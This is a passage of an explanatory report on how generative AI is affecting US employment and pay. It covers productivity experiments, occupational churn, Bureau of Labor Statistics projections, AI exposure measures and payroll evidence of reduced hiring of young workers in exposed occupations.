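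Who gains from AI can also depend on which gap a study measures. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) reports on Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang's research on academic economists. Where AI exposure was greater, economists without research assistants came closer to matching the output of those who had them. But junior economists were further behind senior ones, even though they used AI more. These findings are correlations in publication records, not experimental results, but they suggest that AI can replace an assistant more easily than it can replace experience.

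### Why narrower productivity gaps need not narrow pay

How much of a productivity gain workers keep depends on how their employer pays them. Peng and colleagues paid programmers more for finishing sooner, so someone who took the average time in the Copilot group earned $80, compared with $20 in the group without it. To be fair to participants, Cruces and colleagues instead ranked people only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI, and gave each group the same mix of prizes. AI closed three quarters of the gap in performance, but average prize money was the same in every group.

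Ordinary employers fall in between. A hypothetical support center has 100 novices, who each resolve two problems an hour, and 100 veterans, who each resolve three. The center pays $7 per problem. If AI makes the novices 30 percent more productive but doesn't help the veterans, the veterans' productivity lead falls from 50 percent to 15 percent.

| | Novice's hourly pay | Veteran's hourly pay | Veteran's lead in pay |
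|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $14.00 | $21.00 | 50% |
| After AI, still $7 per problem | $18.20 | $21.00 | 15% |
| After AI, $5 per problem | $13.00 | $15.00 | 15% |
| After AI, fixed hourly wages | $14.00 | $21.00 | 50% |

Only the second row matches the hopeful reading of the experiments. The third shows what could happen if rival centers get the same AI and compete by cutting prices. The pay gap narrows, but everyone in the center earns less than before AI. The rate could also fall because AI makes the job easier to learn, so more people apply. Newcomers from worse-paid jobs might then gain, and the center's customers would benefit from cheaper support.

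In the last row, the employer keeps the whole gain and the pay gap doesn't change. This might not last, because the center now pays $5.38 for each problem a novice resolves and $7 for each one a veteran resolves, so it would want more novices and fewer veterans. Competition for novices could then raise their pay, but only if other employers want them too.

How much workers gain from a more independent AI depends on how their employer pays them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a 17-day trial in August 2024 with 647 Alibaba customer service workers, a random group of whom supervised an AI system that handled suitable chats itself. Alibaba paid workers for each of these chats whether they or the AI had handled it, so they could earn more if volume rose. Another company might pay less for supervising a chat than for conducting one.

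The center could also employ fewer people. Its 200 agents used to resolve 500 problems an hour and can now resolve 560. If customers still have only 500 problems an hour, the center could dismiss either 23 novices, saving $322 an hour, or 20 veterans, saving $420. On cost alone, the veterans' jobs are therefore at greater risk.

That changes if AI starts to handle ordinary problems by itself and leaves people only the difficult ones. Manning expects this to happen in customer service, and doubts that companies would choose their least experienced workers to supervise the AI. His example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that laid off 700 employees and about a year later reported that its AI was doing the work of 700 agents. The workers who gain most from an AI assistant might then be the first it replaces as it improves.

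Noy and Zhang raise the same question about advertising, where a company could have one senior manager direct ChatGPT or ten juniors write prompts and edit the results. Their experiment can't show which arrangement companies will choose. Neither can the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who had no data on wages or who the company hired.

Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, accepts that AI could bring junior workers' wages closer to those of their seniors. But he thinks total income could still become more unequal, because when AI takes over a task, some of the money workers used to earn goes to the owners of capital instead.

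## Which US occupations have grown and which have shrunk

Experiments can measure how much faster people work with AI, but not whom employers then hire. Job counts by occupation can at least show which kinds of work are growing and whether those jobs pay well.

*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) has the longest run of such counts. It combines US census records from 1880 to 2000 with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2001 to 2022 and the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, up to April 2024. Job titles change a lot in 140 years, so for the longest comparisons the paper sorts jobs into about 20 broad groups and calculates each group's share of employment.

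Their index of change, which they call churn, adds up how far each group's share moved, ignoring the direction:

churn = Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment, adding 1.7 points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding 1.4 points. The index counts every shift twice, because any share of employment that one group loses is gained by others. If low-paid and middle-paid work each lose 2 points and high-paid work gains 4, churn is 8 points, although only 4 percent of jobs have moved. Churn would also be 8 points if high-paid work had lost 4 points and the other two groups had gained 2 each. The index therefore measures how fast the job market is changing but not who benefits.

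By this measure, churn was highest from 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and lowest from 1990 to 2017. It was close to its lowest in the 2010s, when a famous study estimated that computers could soon replace nearly half of US employment.

Deming and Summers found that occupational churn was higher from 2010 to 2022 than in any period since the 1970s. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (*Is AI already shaking up labor market?*) that he and Summers, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, had expected to find that not much was changing. Some of the increase in churn is an artifact, because 2010 to 2022 is 12 years and most of the periods they compared it with are ten. Those years also include the pandemic, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster change will last.

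They identify four trends behind it: growth concentrated in well-paid work, a boom in science and computing jobs, a decline in retail sales jobs, and stalled growth in low-paid service jobs. Newer data support some of these trends better than others.

### From polarization to upgrading

For several decades, the standard description of the US job market was polarization, meaning that jobs grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle as machines took over factory and clerical work. Deming and colleagues divided occupations into low-, middle- and high-paid and found that this pattern was strong from 2000 to 2010 and weaker from 2010 to 2016.

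From 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid work each lost about 2 percentage points of employment share, while high-paid work gained slightly more than 4. Economists call this shift upgrading, and much of it happened in offices. The United States had 4 million more managers in 2023 than in 2013 and 3.5 million more people in business and financial jobs, while the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell by almost half a million over a decade.

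The shift toward well-paid work seems to have slowed by 2024. The federal government sorts civilian jobs into 22 major groups, seven of which have median pay above $80,000: management, business and finance, computing, engineering, science, law, and the healthcare group that includes doctors and nurses. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, these seven groups' combined share of employment rose by less than 0.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. The share of high-paid work had risen by an average of about 0.7 points a year between 2016 and 2022. The recent figure covers only one year, and such broad groups don't show moves between better- and worse-paid jobs within them. Still, it isn't what one would expect if generative AI had immediately sped up the shift.

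### Computing jobs and the programmer problem

Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024. Computer occupations accounted for about 60 percent of the growth. But in the household survey, employment in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 6.50 million in 2023 to 6.39 million in 2024.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' other counts, which rely mainly on employers, also show a slowdown. Its *Occupations with the most job growth* lists 1,692,100 software developers in 2023, and a later Bureau table lists 1,717,800 in 2025. That is growth of 1.5 percent in two years, about the same as for all jobs. The number of data scientists grew 36 percent, from a far smaller base.

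Anyone looking for AI's effect on coding jobs has to check which occupation the figures cover. The federal classification separates "computer programmers", who mainly write and test code to someone else's design, from "software developers", who also work out what the software should do. In 2025 there were 110,800 programmers and more than 15 times as many developers. The Bureau projects that by 2035 the number of programmers will fall 7.3 percent and the number of developers will rise 10.2 percent, so the two occupations combined would grow about 9 percent. A report that programming jobs are disappearing could therefore be accurate even as total employment in the two occupations grows.

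Employers can also move people between the programmer and developer titles without changing their work. If companies relabeled 10,000 programmers as developers, the number of programmers would fall by 9 percent and the number of developers would rise by 0.6 percent.

The figures for managers have a similar problem on a larger scale. Deming and colleagues acknowledge that some of the growth in managers probably comes from retitling office supervisors as managers. The number of managers also depends on the survey. The employer survey in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 11.1 million in May 2025, while the household survey counted 20.7 million in 2024. The household survey includes the self-employed and lets people describe their own jobs, which may lead some to overstate their roles.

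### Shops, warehouses and care work

Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 percent of US employment in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023. Deming and colleagues describe this as a 25 percent decline, which refers to the jobs' share of employment. Total employment grew 14.5 percent over the same decade, so the number of retail sales jobs fell by less, probably closer to 13 percent. Deming and colleagues put the loss at 850,000 jobs.

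They see this as an early effect of predictive AI, not chatbots. Online stores have used predictive AI since at least the mid-2010s to recommend products and decide what to stock, and e-commerce's share of retail sales has more than doubled since 2015. Output per hour in retail has recently grown by 4 to 5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent across all sectors. But the evidence for AI's role is only suggestive. Shoppers had plenty of other reasons to buy online, and Deming himself told the Harvard Gazette that the pandemic sped up the change by forcing people into new habits.

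Online shopping also created jobs. The number of stockers and order fillers grew from about 1.8 million in 2013 to about 2.8 million in 2023, a gain larger than the loss of retail sales jobs, and the number of light-truck delivery drivers grew 29 percent. Median pay was $37,090 for stockers in 2024 and $35,410 for retail salespeople in 2025. For many workers, the shift was from one low-paid job to another, while high-paid jobs were growing elsewhere.

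The retail decline may since have paused. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.8 million retail salespersons in May 2024 and 3.9 million a year later. These figures are rounded, so the true increase could be tiny, and the occupation is narrower than the group that Deming and colleagues tracked. But the Bureau also expects little further change, projecting a loss of 0.3 percent by 2035. For cashiers, it projects a loss of 6.5 percent.

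The last of the four trends, in low-paid services, looks different in the newest data. Deming and colleagues found that employment in food service, cleaning, security, personal care and healthcare support stopped growing in the early 2010s. They mainly blame rising wages rather than technology. By 2024, employment in most of these services was back to roughly where it had been 20 years earlier. The exception was healthcare support, which includes the aides who help elderly and disabled people at home.

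Healthcare support is now growing fast. In the household survey, it gained 333,000 workers between 2023 and 2024, while the other four kinds of service work together lost about 52,000. By the Bureau's broader count, jobs for home health and personal care aides rose from 3.96 million in 2023 to 4.68 million in 2025. These aides, whose median pay is $35,800, accounted for about 29 percent of the economy's net job growth. Low-paid employment is growing again, mainly because the population is aging.

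### The 18 occupations that AI was expected to affect

In November 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that it reasonably expected AI to affect, but warned that the list was not definitive. These occupations have about 10 million jobs. Their combined employment fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total US employment rose 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026.

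Customer service representatives lost the most jobs, 130,180, or 4.8 percent. General secretaries (those outside medical, legal and executive offices) lost 31,030, and sales representatives for nontechnical products in wholesale and manufacturing lost 28,670. The steepest decline since May 2022, the last count before ChatGPT, was 26.2 percent, among credit authorizers, checkers and clerks. Only about 12,200 people still held that job in 2025.

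The story also gives a worse figure, which leaves out medical secretaries. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6 percent, as it had the year before. If both figures are right, medical secretaries must have gained roughly 125,000 jobs in a year.

Leaving out medical secretaries makes it easier to see losses that the healthcare boom would otherwise hide. But it also biases the comparison toward losses, because it removes an occupation in which demand grew for reasons unrelated to AI while keeping any in which demand fell for such reasons. Medical secretaries are also informative because the Bureau expects AI to speed up their billing and claims work, but rising demand for healthcare has mattered more so far.

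The losses were much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that general secretaries will lose 30,800 jobs over the entire decade, slightly fewer than the survey recorded in one year. It projects that customer service will lose 153,700 jobs over the decade, and the survey recorded a loss 85 percent as large in the first year.

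Other occupations have departed from their projections. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), a Bureau article, predicted that AI would help reduce the number of claims adjusters from 356,100 to 337,900 by 2034 and would stop the number of paralegals from growing. By 2025, the number of claims adjusters had risen to 376,100, and the number of paralegals had grown by almost 8 percent. The article expected the number of graphic designers to grow by 2 percent over the decade, but by 2025 it had fallen by nearly 5 percent. One year's figures for a single occupation can be noisy, but these results are a reason to doubt lists of jobs that are expected to disappear.

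It is also unclear how much of the decline in office work is new. Front-office workers such as secretaries and typists went from 5.8 percent of US jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024, so most of that fall happened without generative AI. Deming and colleagues found that the employment share of all office and administrative support work fell 22 percent between 2012 and 2022, or about 2.5 percent a year. The Bureau's totals imply that the share fell about 2.9 percent between 2024 and 2025. The two figures come from different data, but they suggest that office work's share of jobs is shrinking only a little faster than before ChatGPT.

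Generative AI could still be causing some of the current decline, for example if the older causes have started to fade. Separating its effect from theirs requires a comparison with similar work that AI affects less.

### The main gainers and losers

The first table shows occupations with large gains between 2023 and 2025, calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' successive counts. The table's projections for the following decade come partly from the Bureau's *Fastest growing occupations*.

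| Growing occupation | Change in jobs, 2023–25 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Median pay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | +715,200 (+18%) | +847,300 | $34,900 |
| Registered nurses | +165,300 (+5%) | +194,700 | $93,600 |
| Project management specialists | +120,700 (+12%) | +73,200 | $100,750 |
| Substance abuse and mental health counselors | +83,600 (+19%) | +98,000 | $59,190 |
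| Medical and health services managers | +77,700 (+14%) | +155,100 | $117,960 |
| Data scientists | +72,700 (+36%) | +95,400 | $112,590 |
| Computer and information systems managers | +72,300 (+12%) | +108,100 | $171,200 |
| Management analysts | +58,800 (+6%) | +109,200 | $101,190 |

Most of these occupations pay well, but home health and personal care aides gained more jobs than the other seven combined. Lists that rank occupations by percentage growth can hide this. For example, the Bureau projects that wind turbine technician jobs will grow 29.5 percent by 2035, adding only 3,500 jobs.

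The next table lists some of the largest job losses projected in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*. Employment of customer service representatives and general secretaries has already fallen.

| Shrinking occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | −200,600 (−6.5%) | $32,880 |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | −156,200 (−6.0%) | $45,010 |
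| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −141,800 (−5.3%) | $44,770 |
| General secretaries | 1,889,800 | −114,100 (−6.0%) | $47,540 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −85,600 (−5.6%) | $50,670 |
| Bank tellers | 339,200 | −44,700 (−13.2%) | $43,030 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −33,600 (−25.5%) | $41,340 |

Of the 30 occupations with the largest projected losses, 24 pay less than the US median of $50,980. The exceptions include claims adjusters, at $78,000, and network administrators, at $99,130.

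This doesn't mean that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects only well-paid work to grow. Its *Top skills by major occupational group* gives projections and median pay for all 22 groups, which fall into three clearly separated clusters.

| Median pay of the occupational group | Share of jobs, 2025 | Projected new jobs, 2025–35 | Projected share, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $80,000 (7 groups) | 27.3% | +3.0 million | 28.1% |
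| $44,000 to $63,000 (9 groups) | 44.5% | +1.0 million | 43.6% |
| Below $39,000 (6 groups) | 28.2% | +1.8 million | 28.3% |

Employment is becoming mildly polarized again. High-paid occupational groups account for about half of the new jobs, and low-paid groups grow faster than middle-paid groups, where office work loses 752,100 jobs.

### How far to trust the projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) is a weak guide to what AI will do. It assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, which rules out mass unemployment. The Bureau considered letting AI raise productivity more in some industries than in others, but decided it had no data on which to base the differences. It admits that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

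Some of the figures look cautious even by historical standards. They imply that office work's share of employment will fall by about 7 percent in ten years, after falling 22 percent between 2012 and 2022.

The Bureau revises its projections every year, and the revisions may be more informative than the projections themselves. Its projected ten-year growth for software developers fell from 17.9 percent to 15.8 percent and then to 10.2 percent in three successive rounds. Its projected loss for general secretaries grew from 1.6 percent to 6.0 percent in a single year.

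The Bureau of Labor Statistics now also rates occupations by their exposure to AI, but it warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a high rating is not a forecast of job losses. For example, according to TechInformed, web developers and customer service representatives are both among the 206 occupations in the highest category, yet the Bureau expects employment to grow 3.8 percent for web developers and shrink 5.3 percent for customer service representatives.

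### More people at the top, or a richer top

From 2016 to 2022, the number of well-paid jobs grew while other work lost ground. This doesn't clearly support the top-20-percent thesis, because it means more people were entering the top group, whereas the thesis describes a fixed fifth of the population pulling away from everyone else.

Suppose 25 of 100 workers earn $100,000 and the other 75 earn $40,000. The top fifth, or 20 people, receives 36.4 percent of all pay. If four of the lower-paid workers move into $100,000 jobs, the high-paid share of employment rises by 4 percentage points, about as much as it did between 2016 and 2022. Total pay grows by $240,000, but the top fifth is still 20 people earning $100,000 each, so its share drops to 34.8 percent. If the original 25 had instead split the same $240,000 as raises, the top fifth's share would have risen to 38.2 percent, with no change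 in the number of workers in each occupation.

Managers are an example of the first kind of growth. They made up 5.0 percent of employees (6.9 million people) in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and 7.2 percent in its *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). Over that decade, their average pay rose 26 percent before adjusting for inflation, from $115,020 to $145,260. But average pay across all occupations rose 44 percent, so managers went from earning 2.4 times the overall average to 2.1 times.

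Title inflation probably explains part of this, since promoting an office supervisor to manager lowers managers' average pay. The Bureau also changed its estimation method during the decade. Still, the number of managers grew and their pay became less exceptional, which is hard to reconcile with a closed elite taking the gains. The average could hide a few executives who did extremely well, though.

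Occupation counts are also weak evidence for either side because they don't track individual workers. When clerical jobs disappear and management jobs appear, the clerks don't necessarily become managers. About two thirds of workers in management and business jobs have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third of those in sales and office support. Many of the new managers were probably graduates who would never have been clerks, while former clerks may have retired, taken worse jobs or stopped working. A shift toward better jobs can therefore help the next generation while hurting the people whose jobs it replaces.

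The timing also makes it hard to attribute these changes to generative AI. The stall in low-paid services and the boom in STEM began in the early 2010s, the retail decline began around 2013, and the upgrading began in 2016. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Deming and colleagues thought in 2024 that it was too early to see any direct effect of generative AI on employment.

Since then, developer jobs have grown slowly, care jobs have grown quickly, and office jobs have kept shrinking. Between 2024 and 2025, healthcare support gained about 439,000 jobs, more than the net gain for the whole economy, while office and administrative support lost about 533,000. If that continues, the job market will fit Georgieva's forecast of a squeezed middle better than the top-20-percent thesis, although an aging population would explain much of the growth in low-wage jobs.

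## Employment in occupations exposed to AI

Job counts alone can't separate AI's effect from older trends, such as the long decline in office work. Researchers therefore rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, or already does, and compare employment across the ranking. The most detailed US study of this kind found a large shortfall in jobs for people in their early twenties, but studies of workers of all ages have mostly found very little difference.

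### How researchers measure exposure and usage

The payroll study below uses an exposure score from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), who had experts and GPT-4 judge whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A common version of the score gives half weight to tasks that would need software built around the chatbot, rather than the chatbot alone.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for three, a chatbot with extra software could halve it for another four, and neither would help much with the other three. The software tasks count half, so the occupation's exposure score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The score would be 0.3 if only the chatbot tasks counted and 0.7 if the software tasks counted in full.

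Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from abilities instead of tasks. They asked survey respondents whether each of ten uses of AI was related to the abilities that jobs require.

Measures of observed usage come from AI companies' logs. Anthropic matches work-related use of its Claude models to occupational tasks and gives more weight to tasks that people mostly hand over to the AI. Microsoft matches conversations with its Copilot assistant to broader work activities and accounts for how often the AI succeeds. Neither measure shows who used the AI, so if a shop owner asks Claude to draft a contract, measured usage may rise for lawyers.

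The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its four exposure categories from three theoretical scores and these two usage measures. It converts all five to percentile ranks, takes the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the usage ranks, and groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. The theoretical scores are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, so they may be badly out of date for work that AI agents can now do alone.

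Brookings notes that several office occupations rank high on potential exposure to AI but low on current usage. A study based on exposure would count clerks in these occupations as affected, while one based on usage might put them in the comparison group. If AI is already eliminating clerical jobs through software that doesn't appear in the Claude or Copilot logs, the usage-based study will underestimate the job losses.

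Both measures tend to be higher in better-paid work. According to Morgan Stanley, median pay is about twice as high in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. In the survey Barr cited, workers with graduate degrees were about four times as likely to use AI as those with no more than a high school education. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations therefore also means comparing graduates with non-graduates, which makes AI's effect harder to isolate.

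Estimates of AI use at work vary widely. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that about 20 percent of US firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, while over 40 percent of workers in a household survey use it on the job. Counting firms gives a lower figure than counting workers because large firms adopt AI more often.

### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure score.

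Across all ages, employment growth differed little by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew about 6 percent at these firms overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the less exposed ones had 110. The study's headline figure of 19 percent is the gap between 89 and 110, as a share of 110. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young people in exposed jobs lost them.

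Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, roughly in line with less exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed fifths, and by at least as much in the most exposed, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the shortfall in young workers' employment to reduced hiring.

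How people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell more in occupations where Claude users more often delegated whole tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in such delegation was associated with a decline of about 10 percent for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the relationship weakened with age. Use that complements workers had no clear relationship with young people's employment but was associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved in the decline, since interest rates have no obvious connection to whether people delegate tasks to Claude. But tasks that are easy to delegate to AI may also be easy to automate with ordinary software or send abroad.

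### Updates and national data

The shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent by June 2026. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year before, the 34th consecutive month of decline.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, last updated on October 21, also shows muted signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. But its figures for men and women suggest that the weakness has recently become less specific to AI-exposed work.

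| Workers aged 22–25 | Change per year since November 2022 | Change in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Employment in exposed occupations is shrinking slightly faster than before. Women's employment in the least exposed occupations has also started to shrink, so the difference in growth between exposed and least exposed occupations has narrowed from 5.8 percentage points to 1.8 for women. For men, it has narrowed from 5.2 to 4.2. The least exposed fifth of occupations employs only 6.4 percent of the workers in the sample, so these figures could be volatile.

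The national shortfall is probably smaller than 19 percent, because ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average employer and young people they don't hire may find similar work elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, and the 2.2-point gap could be due to chance.

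The gap in professional, information and financial services is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The results conflict in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations did somewhat worse in the payroll data but much better in the survey. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of this conflict, but the close match in the first three industries suggests that the decline there is real.

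Government payroll records also show a decline. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau grouped workers by industry and state, because the records don't include occupations. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

Hiring dropped immediately, though, and employers can hardly have reorganized their work around ChatGPT within weeks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that some of the trends Tucker found may have started before ChatGPT was released. It also cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that found more exposed sectors gained jobs through 2024.

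### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores can't show whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to find out from résumés and job postings in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. The paper's May 2026 version covers 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to put generative AI to use.

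From early 2023, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell sharply compared with firms that hadn't, according to an abstract published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). Senior employment did not fall in the same way.

Comparing firms this way helps rule out shocks that hit all employers equally. But a software company that hired too many juniors in 2021 might both stop recruiting them and advertise for AI specialists. The decline also started early, which is a reason for doubt here, as it is in Tucker's data.

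Results are more positive when adoption is measured by companies' spending on AI. In an analysis by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, cited by SIEPR, employment at adopting firms grew 10 percent in the two years after adoption, and the heaviest spenders accounted for the growth. A firm can grow while hiring fewer juniors, so this is consistent with Hosseini and Lichtinger. Companies that are already expanding also have more money to spend on AI, so the result doesn't prove that AI created the jobs.

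Denmark has better data than the US on who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had essentially no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. They also found that workplaces adopting chatbots mainly reorganized tasks rather than cutting staff. Early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but changes in headcount at those workplaces don't explain the decline. This suggests that young people can lose ground in exposed occupations for reasons other than AI. However, Denmark's labor market differs from the American one, and its firms may have responded differently.

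### Why national statistics show so little

Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen slightly less for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than for the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). These figures come from SIEPR, which extended an analysis by Eckhardt and Goldschlag to 2026 using the Current Population Survey and Felten, Raj and Seamans's exposure score.

This is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but it probably wouldn't show a hiring freeze for beginners. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't count toward any occupation. A graduate who worked in a café during college counts as an unemployed café worker, which raises the unemployment rate in a less exposed occupation.

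Young workers are also too few to have much effect on total employment in exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If they make up the same share of exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall among them would reduce that total by about 1.4 percent.

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for AI's effect on the occupational mix, meaning each occupation's share of all jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported in 2025 that the mix had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. A 2026 Brookings review says the mix has changed over the past three years at about the same pace as after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, and that the change has not sped up since ChatGPT's release.

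This test is also poor at detecting what the payroll study found. About 57 percent of the young workers in that study were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, a group that would make up about 4 percent of all workers. If 19 percent of their jobs had moved to other occupations, the occupational mix would have shifted by only 0.8 percentage points over three and a half years. If firms had instead filled junior developers' positions with senior developers, the mix wouldn't have changed at all.

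These findings are therefore compatible with a serious decline in hiring of young people, but they are much harder to reconcile with the bottom four fifths of American workers losing ground because of AI. Other broad data support the same conclusion. In the Census Bureau's business survey, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and gains are as common as losses. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also detected no employment effect in occupations where people use Claude heavily, but found slower wage growth.

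In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and weren't studying. If AI were keeping graduates out of work, the effect should be easiest to see in summer, because their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher then.

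Unemployment among young graduates didn't spike compared with previous summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

New graduates were still struggling. SIEPR reports that their unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the four years before it, so a gradual deterioration might not show up as a spike. Graduates may also have taken worse jobs rather than stay unemployed.

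### Why AI can raise or lower demand for an occupation

Weak average effects can also hide gains in some occupations and losses in others. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that the effect on an occupation depends both on how much of its work AI can do and on how AI's capabilities are spread across its tasks. They measured task exposure at US firms from 2010 to 2023, so most of their evidence comes from machine learning before ChatGPT.

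In their model, demand for workers in an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises. But for a given average, demand is higher when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their time to the tasks that AI can't do.

A simplified version shows how the two effects combine. Suppose AI can fully do a share *p* of an occupation's equally important tasks and none of the rest. Average exposure is *p*, and the variance of exposure across tasks is *p*(1 − *p*). If *a* is the strength of the harm from average exposure and *b* the strength of the benefit from concentration, then

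change in demand = *b* × *p*(1 − *p*) − *a* × *p*

When *b* is larger than *a*, demand rises if *p* is below 1 − *a*/*b* and falls if *p* is above it. If *b* is twice *a*, for example, the turning point is half of the tasks. An accountant might benefit when AI takes over two tasks out of ten but lose out when it takes over eight.

The model implies that an occupation that has benefited from AI so far could start to lose as AI improves. It also suggests that ordinary exposure scores leave out an important difference between occupations. The score can be the same whether AI does half the tasks completely or half of every task, but in the first case workers can shift their effort to the remaining tasks.

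This could also help explain why employment fell for young workers but not for older ones in the same occupations. A junior developer may spend most of the day on well-specified coding, while a senior one also decides what to build and deals with clients. AI might then take over most of the junior's tasks but only a few of the senior's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books more easily than knowledge they gain from experience.

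Hampole and colleagues also found that firms using AI became more productive and grew, which raised their employment across all occupations. That growth offset much of the loss in highly exposed occupations, so the overall effect on employment was small.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brookings describes research by Iscenko and Curto Millet, which found that job postings in exposed occupations started to fall during those months. AI can't have caused the start of that decline.

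Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their results. They compared young workers' employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, first without controls and then with several.

| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in percentage points, firms followed since 2018 | Gap in percentage points, firms followed since 2021 |
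|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work in job postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The interest-rate control may not capture how much higher rates hurt software companies in 2022, because it is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which were strongest in goods-producing industries such as construction. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is more convincing evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

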